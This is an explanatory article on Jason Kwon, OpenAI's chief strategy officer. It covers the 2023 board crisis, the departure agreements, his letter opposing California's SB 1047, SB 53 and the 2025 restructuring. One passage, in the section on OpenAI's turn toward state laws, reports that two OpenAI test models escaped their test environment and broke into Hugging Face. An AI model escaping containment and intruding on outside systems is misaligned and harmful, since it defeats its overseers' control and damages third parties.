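# Jason Kwon's defense of OpenAI's restructuring, regulation stance and subpoenas of critics

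## Jason Kwon's career and his work as OpenAI's top lawyer

Jason Kwon is the chief strategy officer of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. From 2021 to 2023 he was its general counsel, the head of its in-house lawyers. He is known mainly through the company's disputes. In August 2024 he wrote a letter opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety protocols for the largest AI models. He later defended OpenAI's restructuring, a change of corporate form completed in October 2025. That same month he also defended the company's subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to nonprofit groups that had criticized it. Earlier controversies had also involved Kwon or the legal department he once ran: the firing of chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, the contracts OpenAI asked departing employees to sign, and lawsuits over the books in its training data.

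Kwon has a bachelor's degree from Georgetown and a law degree from Berkeley, and early in his career he worked as a software engineer and product manager. According to a 2026 conference biography, Stanford Law School's *Jason Kwon*, he was then an associate at the law firm Goodwin, assistant general counsel at the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, and general counsel of Y Combinator Continuity, an investment fund of the startup accelerator that Altman once ran. Legal Dive, a trade publication for corporate lawyers, reports that he was also general counsel of ZeroDown, a real estate startup. He joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and held the post when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. He became chief strategy officer in July 2023, according to the Observer (2024), and Che Chang succeeded him as top lawyer the same month, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Supercool': OpenAI’s New Top Lawyer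 Preps to Face Novel Issues* (2023). So Kwon was no longer general counsel when the board fired Altman that November, although some accounts of that autumn mention a "head lawyer" who seems to be him. According to his latest biography, which the anti-scam alliance GASA published for one of its events, he oversees policy, legal, risk, social impact research, international work, marketing and communications. The Stanford biography lists "people" and leaves out marketing and communications. Both include legal, so he still oversees the lawyers three years after giving up the general counsel title.

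### OpenAI's structure before 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit to raise money from investors and pay employees in equity. Investors in that company could earn returns only up to a fixed cap. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organization and chose the company's chief executive.

Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for their organization's benefit. At an ordinary company, this mostly means looking after the shareholders' investment. OpenAI's directors had no such obligation, as Fortune (2023) pointed out in the week of the crisis, and investors had no say over who sat on the board. The directors had to serve the nonprofit's mission, which its articles of incorporation define as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI,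 is the usual name for a system that could match or beat people at most tasks. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by opponents of the later restructuring, goes further and describes the public as the beneficiary to whom the directors owed their duty. Even if some of the letter's legal conclusions are wrong, the directors had no obligation to earn back any of the $13 billion Microsoft had put into OpenAI.

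A weakness of this arrangement was that the board could dismiss the chief executive but could not make the staff stay, and if they left, the nonprofit would control very little.

### The November 2023 board crisis

On November 16, 2023, four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Verge (2026). The board announced its decision the next day, a Friday. It said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned within hours.

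Kwon first appears in the public story on Saturday night, when he sent employees a memo saying OpenAI was "optimistic" about getting Altman and Brockman back. The Information, a technology news site, obtained the memo, and *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) repeated its report in a chronology of the weekend. Earlier that day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had told staff in his own memo that the firing resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board and had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. By Sunday Altman and Brockman were at the company's headquarters, where Murati and other executives were pressing the board to take them back and then resign.

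On that Saturday, only the board that had just fired Altman could reinstate him, and it had not agreed to do so. When Kwon wrote in the memo that "OpenAI" was optimistic, he can only have meant its management. This suggests that he sided with management, though one quoted word is too little evidence of a theory of corporate governance. He was right about the outcome. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back, with a new board of Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo.

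Toner said that an OpenAI lawyer told her that week that firing Altman might bring the company down, and that she would be in breach of her fiduciary duties if she did not resign at once. She called this an "intimidation tactic" in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal* that December. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) summarized the interview for *Fortune*. Toner did not name the lawyer, and the description fits several people, since OpenAI by then had a general counsel, a deputy and a growing staff under them.

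The strength of the argument, whoever made it, depends on what the directors' duty was for. At a normal company it would have been strong, because directors who knowingly wreck the business are failing the people they serve. Toner answered that OpenAI was not a normal company and that even its destruction might "align with the mission". In principle this follows from OpenAI's structure, since a board with a duty to humanity might well have to shut down a company whose work had become a danger to humanity. But the mission also gave the lawyer's side a case. Altman had arranged to take most of the staff to Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to humanity, so OpenAI's collapse would probably have moved the same work somewhere with less oversight. Murati, who did not defend Altman's conduct, later criticized the board's decision and testified that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling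 apart". Still, the lawyer's argument does not show why Toner's only lawful course was to resign rather than, say, stay on and negotiate. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the events for OpenAI, found that the board had acted within its broad discretion in firing Altman, but that his conduct had not made it necessary.

Kwon came up again two and a half years later, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit origins. On May 6, 2026, the court watched a video deposition in which Murati described an episode from her time as chief technology officer (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, The Verge). Altman had told her that the legal department had decided one new model did not need to go through OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release. She checked with Kwon,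 and testified that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she sent the model to the board anyway. She answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

A version of this story had been in print for a year, in a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article by Keach Hagey on the reasons for the firing, which the blogger thezvi discussed in *OpenAI #12*. In Hagey's account, the model was GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI's head lawyer denied having said what Altman attributed to the legal department. If this happened in the autumn of 2023, when GPT-4 Turbo came out, the general counsel was already Chang. Murati's testimony suggests that the lawyer was Kwon, whom people at the company may well have still treated as its senior lawyer. The two versions also seem to differ on what happened next. Thezvi writes of a "decision not to go through the safety board", but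 Murati swore that the model did go through it.

Murati's account carries some weight because she spoke under oath and from her own knowledge of both conversations. But she did not recount what Kwon told her, only that it did not match what Altman had said, and she described the difference with the rather mild word "misalignment". She did not think the two men had simply understood the lawyers' decision differently, though that can happen. Her distrust of Altman also went beyond this case. When lawyers asked about his candor toward her by the fall of 2023, she replied "Not always", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

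If anything, the episode reflects well on Kwon. Murati asked him whether a claim about legal advice was true, and his answer gave her reason to doubt it. According to the blogger's summary of Hagey, Sutskever then included the incident in the complaints he compiled for the board, so Kwon's answer became part of the case for firing Altman. On the Saturday after the firing, Kwon wrote to the staff in hope of Altman's return. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because he may not have known what was in Sutskever's file, and a person can correct the chief executive on a fact and still think the company needs him.

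### The departure agreements

Kwon's signature appears on documents from the second controversy. On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was making departing employees sign an agreement that barred them from criticizing the company for life. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, she wrote that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

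Vox followed up days later with the documents themselves, and these make it possible to see how the thing worked.

1. OpenAI employees often received most of their pay as equity, in "units" of a holding company. Units vested on a schedule, and employees assumed, as people at startups generally do, that nobody could take back a vested unit any more than last year's salary.
2. The holding company's incorporation documents contained a different rule. A former employee who did not sign a general release within 60 days would lose their vested units. Altman signed these documents on April 10, 2023.
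3. On leaving, the employee received a separation letter with the same condition. Anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" in order to keep them. Kwon signed this letter, together with Diane Yoon, the vice president of people.
4. A release is normally a promise not to sue. OpenAI's agreement also contained the secrecy terms and a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a person to criticize a company. Lightcap signed that one. A contract needs each side to give something, and here the company's contribution was to let people keep what they had already earned.

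In two cases that Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days instead of 60, which left little time to find a lawyer. One employee who asked for two more weeks was reminded by email that not signing "could impact your equity" and assured that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

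When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, the company switched to another threat. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and OpenAI's staff depended on occasional "tender offers", which were sales arranged by the company. In the new paperwork, the company warned the former employee that without a signature "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would have kept his equity but had no way to sell it. This was compatible with Altman's public assurance on May 18 that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity.

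Altman apologized in the same post, took the blame and wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a separate message to staff, which leaked to Vox, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and wrote that the team had caught it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he wrote. He told Vox that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused "great people who have worked hard for us" and was working to fix the problem as quickly as possible.

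Kwon's apology accepted blame fairly directly by corporate standards, but he described his fault as having been slow to notice the problem. Vox pointed out that the separation letter states the condition in plain language above his name, and asked how executives could have signed such papers without realizing what was going on. That is a fair question, and harder for a lawyer to answer than for anybody else. There could be an innocent explanation, since companies put an officer's signature on form letters that the officer may have last read years ago, and the provision was two years old when Kwon arrived. But somebody wrote the 60-day rule into the holding company's incorporation documents in April 2023, when Kwon was general counsel, which weakens the idea that he merely inherited it. Only Altman signed those documents, and Vox did not establish who drafted them or whether Kwon read them.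 Kwon may have overlooked the term or failed to see what it would do to people, but it is much harder to believe that he had no chance to see it.

His timeline raises a smaller difficulty. If the team noticed the problem about a month before the story broke, it did so in April 2024, and at least one of the emails insisting on a seven-day deadline was also sent that spring. Vox didn't give the email's exact date, so it may have been sent before the discovery. But former employees learned they were free of the clause only after the press had written about it, and OpenAI said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

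OpenAI promised never to take away vested equity, whether or not people had signed. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. It also released former employees from the clauses they had already signed, except where the promise was mutual, and promised to tell them so. Vox called this a huge step forward from Altman's first apology. But OpenAI made no commitment on tender offers. A spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that OpenAI did not expect this to change.

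The question of who knew came up again in April 2025, when twelve former employees filed an amicus brief, an argument from people who are not parties to a case, in Musk's lawsuit. It was accompanied by a declaration from Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its rival Anthropic. Fortune (2025) quoted him as calling Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement. Nobody has produced comparable testimony about Kwon, and the evidence of what Kwon knew is still his signature and his own message.

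### Copyright

The copyright suits began around the time Kwon was handing over to Chang. By the summer of 2023, the comedian Sarah Silverman and several authors were suing OpenAI for infringement, and a California law firm had brought a separate case over data the company had scraped from the internet. That July, OpenAI hired Renny Hwang from Google to run its litigation. In court, the company has relied on fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Kwon oversees the lawyers, but this argument is OpenAI's and not necessarily his own reasoning.

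The same caution applies to the dispute over Library Genesis, an online "shadow library" of pirated books. OpenAI had material from it and deleted it, and the authors and news publishers suing the company want to know why. The reason could matter because American law allows much higher damages against a defendant who knew it was infringing. On October 1, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion and about its plans for acquiring more books, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). OpenAI had argued that the messages were confidential, but Wang found that most of them did not qualify as legal advice. Nothing in the reported ruling ties the deletion to Kwon. Wang had yet to decide on the plaintiffs' request for OpenAI's communications with its attorneys about the deletion.

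## The letter against SB 1047 and the case for federal rules

Kwon argued against SB 1047 under his own name in a letter to Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who wrote the bill. OpenAI sent the letter on August 21, 2024, a week before the final votes, with the word "OPPOSE" in the subject line (OpenAI, 2024). In it, Kwon said that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models, the most capable and usually most expensive AI models of their time.

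### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have affected very few companies. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A company that adapted an existing model would have been covered only if it spent more than $10 million on the work.

- Before training a model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for dangers and when it would order a shutdown. The company had to publish it, with sensitive parts removed.
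- Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or help cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.
- From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

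The attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, a first penalty would be at most about $10 million, plus any damages. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that, the week before Kwon wrote, lawmakers dropped the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before any catastrophe had happened. Anthropic had suggested the change. The bill would also have protected employees who took safety concerns to the attorney general.

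### Kwon's arguments

Kwon gave most weight to national security. He wrote that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks have implications "best managed by the federal government", and named agencies including the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute. The argument has some merit, because a state attorney general has no classified knowledge of weapons and would struggle to judge how much a model helps someone build one. But SB 1047 left the testing to developers and required them to consider the Safety Institute's guidance. The bill also yielded to federal preemption, so Congress could have overridden it at any time with a law on the same matter.

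He added that states would "compete with the federal government for scarce talent and resources", spreading the available expertise more thinly. The bill's new Board of Frontier Models would have had nine members, including an expert on weapons, one on AI safety and one on the cybersecurity of infrastructure. California alone would hardly have depleted the federal government's supply of experts, even counting the technical staff the attorney general would have needed. The concern would have been more plausible if many states had copied the bill.

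Kwon also warned that "a patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and weaken the United States against China. He compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which he said are regulated mainly by the federal government. Conflicting state rules are a burden for a company that sells one product nationwide, but Kwon did not name any state law that conflicted with SB 1047. He was also willing to let states regulate hiring bias and deepfakes, and help build data centers and power plants. Rules on hiring and deepfakes would apply to far more companies than SB 1047, and could differ from state to state just as easily. The patchwork argument alone therefore can't explain why Kwon accepted those rules but opposed SB 1047, so he also needed the national security argument.

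Kwon also warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of the state. He offered no evidence beyond the opinions of members of Congress, and he did not say that OpenAI would leave.

Finally, Kwon said that federal work was already under way. He cited the safety commitments that leading AI companies had made voluntarily to the White House in 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI, and several bills in Congress. OpenAI had endorsed three of them:

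- the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress;
- the CREATE AI Act, to widen access to the computing and other resources that AI research needs;
- the National Science Foundation AI Education Act, to train workers and students.

Kwon gave these as examples of bills "to regulate frontier AI models", but by his own descriptions, none of them would have required a developer to do anything. This is the weakest part of the letter, because his whole case was that California should defer to federal rules, and the ones he cited were either voluntary or about something else.

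### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill" and had conceded that its core was "reasonable and implementable". He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but it had not, and he doubted that it would. He said that by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law, and Californians would have no such protection. California acted on online privacy because Congress had not, which also counts against Kwon's comparison with the internet.

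Wiener's first claim is nearly right. Kwon did object to the provisions that gave enforcement to the attorney general and set up the Board of Frontier Models. He mentioned the safety protocols only to say that a state should not be policing them. He did not argue that testing, audits, shutdown capability or reasonable care would be unworkable or too expensive, and he did not mention the whistleblower protections. But he never called the bill's core reasonable and implementable. He made the much smaller concession that OpenAI supported "the intent behind some of its provisions".

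Wiener called the claim that companies would leave California a "tired argument" (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*). The bill would have applied to any company offering its models to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters, so moving to Texas would not have exempted OpenAI. Companies could still have stopped releasing models in California, the other possibility Lofgren raised, though few would willingly give up a market of that size.

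### The former employees' letter

The day after Kwon wrote, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), who had both resigned from OpenAI, sent California's leaders the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They called the company's complaints "not constructive" and said these did not seem to be in good faith. They wrote that the federal efforts Kwon had cited were "woefully inadequate" because none of them protected whistleblowers or stopped a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. If Congress did act, it could override California's law. They also noted that OpenAI had talked of leaving Europe over the EU's AI Act but had stayed.

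Kokotajlo and Saunders's most awkward point for OpenAI was that the company had already promised to do most of what SB 1047 required, in its commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. If so, the bill would mainly have added publicity and legal consequences. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo called opposing the bill "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022", under which voluntary commitments were to become a template for legislation. He and Saunders also gave reasons not to rely on the company's word, including the departure agreements and a release of GPT-4 in India that, they said, had broken OpenAI's internal safety procedures.

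A company can keep a voluntary promise and still honestly prefer that a federal agency enforce it, so none of this proves bad faith. But Kwon had not explained what should protect the public until such an agency existed, and OpenAI's reply did not explain it either. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position" and referred the reporter to Kwon's letter (*Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2024). Kwon had written that letter before Saunders and Kokotajlo sent theirs, so he could not have been responding to them.

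In October 2025, Kwon wrote that OpenAI had told its staff they were free to disagree with it about regulation, "like during the 1047 debate". He linked to a post from the time of that debate, which showed the company telling employees they could sign a petition supporting the bill.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, as OpenAI had wanted, but mostly for reasons Kwon had not given. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. A law that met Newsom's objections might well have covered more companies.

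Kwon and the governor both feared holding back innovation, and both put some trust in the AI Safety Institute. But the governor did not accept Kwon's central argument. He wrote that he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

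### SB 53 and the word "oppose"

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law a year later to the day, as O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) recounts. It is much lighter than SB 1047, with no equivalent of that bill's audits, shutdown requirement or ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties. In an analysis of an earlier version, California State Assembly staff noted that the bill set no particular standards for companies' safety plans and only made companies explain what they were doing.

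While the legislature was still debating the bill, OpenAI wrote to Newsom again, this time in a letter signed by Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice for AI, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He added that OpenAI had announced it would sign the European code and had committed to testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that succeeded the AI Safety Institute. Under his proposal, OpenAI would have counted as compliant with California's law almost from the start.

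Two months later Kwon wrote on X, "We did not oppose SB53; we provided comments for harmonization with other standards." thezvi reproduces the post in *OpenAI #15*. Kwon was defending a subpoena for documents from Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, about the bill, among other things. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, had just accused OpenAI of "trying to gut the bill" by seeking to have its requirements waived for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government.

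Kwon's statement is true in a narrow sense. His own letter on SB 1047 carried the word "OPPOSE", whereas Lehane's did not mention SB 53 by number or ask for a veto. Harmonization is a fair description of the European half of the proposal because, as Lehane pointed out, the EU's code contains requirements similar to many of those under discussion in California. It does not fit the federal half, because CAISI's agreements are voluntary and concern tests of a model's national security risks. A company could sign one without publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident to California. Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that the change could have exempted the largest developers from the law's key requirements. Calvin was right about the letter as worded, and a request to excuse the main companies from a bill is opposition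 to most of what the bill does.

Lehane later said OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53 and that the final version offered a clearer way to align with federal standards. The company supported the bill only after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### OpenAI's turn toward state laws

The federal measures that Kwon relied on did not last. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and the three bills that OpenAI had endorsed died when that Congress ended the same month. Saunders and Kokotajlo's doubts about Washington had proved sound within five months. No law protected the AI Safety Institute, so the new administration was able to give it a new purpose and take "safety" out of its name, though it kept the institute open.

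OpenAI's position began to shift after that, most visibly in the summer of 2026. In July, two models OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's law did not require OpenAI to disclose this, but it did. On August 21, two years to the day after Kwon's letter, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted developers to monitor models for dangerous behavior and strengthen cybersecurity throughout training and evaluation.

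SB 1047 would have partly achieved this. Its security duties began before training. It also counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a reportable incident if that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The break-in at Hugging Face might have met that test, and OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general.

In September Lehane went further, writing that until Congress acts, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar", which is close to what Wiener had said in 2024. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws that OpenAI has supported. The New York and Illinois laws each include a duty that was also in SB 1047. The New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report critical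 safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*. The Illinois law is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Lehane also endorsed four more California bills, including one that would guard against biological threats by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards. Kwon had put biological risks first among the matters he said the federal government should handle. Because the standards are federal, the two positions do not fully conflict, but California would be the one to make them binding.

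Under this approach, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states pass similar laws and Congress eventually turns them into a national standard. This would address Kwon's fear of a patchwork fairly well, provided the states do copy each other. "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me," Calvin wrote. He also found OpenAI's talk of having supported SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the request to cover models before release.

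Lehane says OpenAI reconsidered some bills because AI has become much more capable. A less flattering explanation is that expensive rules protect established companies. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed monitoring could work as a "moat" against smaller rivals, though he thought it might also be necessary. Both explanations could be true. OpenAI's statements about the change all come from Lehane and his team, so they show a change in the company's position but not necessarily in Kwon's.

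### Preemption in Congress

OpenAI still prefers federal rules, and Congress has begun to draft them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that OpenAI and three competitors would face audits twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced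 AI.

A stricter Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but it would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would provide the single federal authority Kwon asked for in 2024, along with a duty much like the one in SB 1047 and a power to block releases that California never proposed to give its officials. In November, New York was still registering developers under its own law, which no federal statute had displaced.

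Kwon has a new team, Strategic Futures, working on questions of this kind. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI and written much of President Trump's AI Action Plan, would run it from July 6. Ball reports to Kwon, according to *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026). The team is to study the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and how AI companies should relate to governments and the rest of society.

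## The case Kwon made for OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2024, seven weeks after Kwon's letter against SB 1047, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI. She was reacting to news that the company planned to free its for-profit arm from the nonprofit's control. The restructuring took another year, and the nonprofit kept more power than OpenAI had first proposed.

Kwon defended the restructuring on October 30, 2025, two days after it closed, at an online event of the OpenAI Forum, the company's community of outside experts. He spoke alongside Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, and a colleague of theirs hosted. Nobody pressed him on the critics' objections, though he raised one himself. OpenAI (2025) published the transcript.

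### How the plan changed

OpenAI's original plan, published in December 2024, was to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" (OpenAI, 2024), while the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

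On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It kept the rest of the plan, including the removal of the caps on investors' profits. Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI’s big reversal on its planned restructuring*, asked whether new investors could still dilute the nonprofit's control. The final terms largely protect against this by giving the nonprofit a special class of shares with the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. The PBC also cannot create competing voting shares without the nonprofit's consent, except in some acquisitions.

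The deal closed on October 28. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. These figures imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The foundation promised to spend $25 billion, about 19 percent of the value of its stake, on curing diseases and on "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against AI's risks. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) gave no date for the spending, and the stake consists of shares, not cash.

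The three versions compare as follows, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by critics who had campaigned against the plan:

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints the PBC's directors and can halt models on safety grounds |
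| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |

### "Funky structure risk"

Kwon mainly argued that AI research had turned out to need "a lot more compute than we originally thought", and that computing power on that scale takes enormous investment. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI. By May 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank alone was ready to invest up to $30 billion.

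Kwon, who had been a lawyer for venture funds, then explained why the legal form mattered to such investors. They will accept technology risk, the chance that the product won't work, and perhaps market risk, the chance that nobody will buy it. They do not want legal risk or "funky structure risk", because these are unrelated to the bet they are trying to make. OpenAI had to explain its unusual arrangements in every funding round, and although it always managed, this kept getting harder. Delaware has had PBCs for more than ten years, and some of them trade on the stock market, so investors have less to investigate before they commit.

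One obvious objection is that the old structure had not stopped anyone from investing. When the plan came out, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had recently raised $6.6 billion, the largest venture capital round in history. Kwon brought this up unprompted, saying that people who read about OpenAI's fundraising might wonder why it needed more capital, but that at OpenAI "more" meant "substantially more".

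Decent evidence supports Kwon's case. In a letter of May 15, 2025 to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that "many potential investors" had declined to join its recent rounds because of its governance. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, and the press had reported that one of those rounds was oversubscribed. But Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter published in April, quoted an OpenAI court filing which said that some who did invest had insisted on the right to withdraw funding or reclaim their money if the company failed to simplify its structure. Part of the record funding OpenAI raised under the old structure therefore depended on a promise to abandon it.

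The argument explains the end of the profit caps much better than it explains the attempt to end nonprofit control, because caps directly limit what an investor can earn. The open letter's signatories, who included Encode's Nathan Calvin and several Nobel laureates, complained that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying its finances also required removing the nonprofit. SoftBank's response to the May reversal soon supported their complaint. It reaffirmed its investment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025), and its finance chief said that "nothing has really changed".

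The final structure is also not quite the familiar one Kwon described. Few investors have probably seen a PBC in which a nonprofit with a quarter of the shares appoints every director and can halt a product. When Altman announced the reversal, he said raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company" (Fortune, 2025).

### What the nonprofit gave up

At the Forum, Kwon did not mention the caps on investors' returns, although they were among the most unusual parts of OpenAI's old structure. The earliest investors could earn at most 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could have earned no more than $1 billion. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

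Whether the nonprofit got a good price for that right depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. If OpenAI becomes very valuable but not extraordinarily so, 26 percent of the whole company is probably worth far more than 2 percent plus profits above caps that few investors would ever reach. But OpenAI once said that if it succeeded it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. In that case the old terms would have given the nonprofit nearly all the value, while the new ones give most of it to other shareholders. Outsiders cannot calculate how valuable OpenAI would have to become for the old terms to be better for the nonprofit, because OpenAI has not published the details of the caps.

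The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This would return some of the lost value. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that it would give the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when the public might need caution. The 26 percent stake already gives the nonprofit such a reason, and the warrant strengthens it.

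Achiam, rather than Kwon, gave OpenAI's best answer. He said the nonprofit would have waited a long time for large sums under the old arrangement, but can now spend while the technology is still developing. This is a good argument for giving the nonprofit some money early, but it does not show that OpenAI had to remove the caps.

### Safety decisions at the nonprofit

Kwon described a legal detail that he thought many people had missed and said it makes a practical difference. The Safety and Security Committee, the board committee with the final say on safety standards and model releases, belongs to the nonprofit, so its members have a nonprofit director's fiduciary duty to the mission. An ordinary PBC director would have to weigh shareholders' returns when deciding whether to release a risky model, but a member of this committee is not allowed to.

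He described the mechanism correctly, and the attorneys general had made it stronger than he suggested. Their main conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025):

- On safety and security, the PBC's own directors must also consider only the mission.
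- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds.
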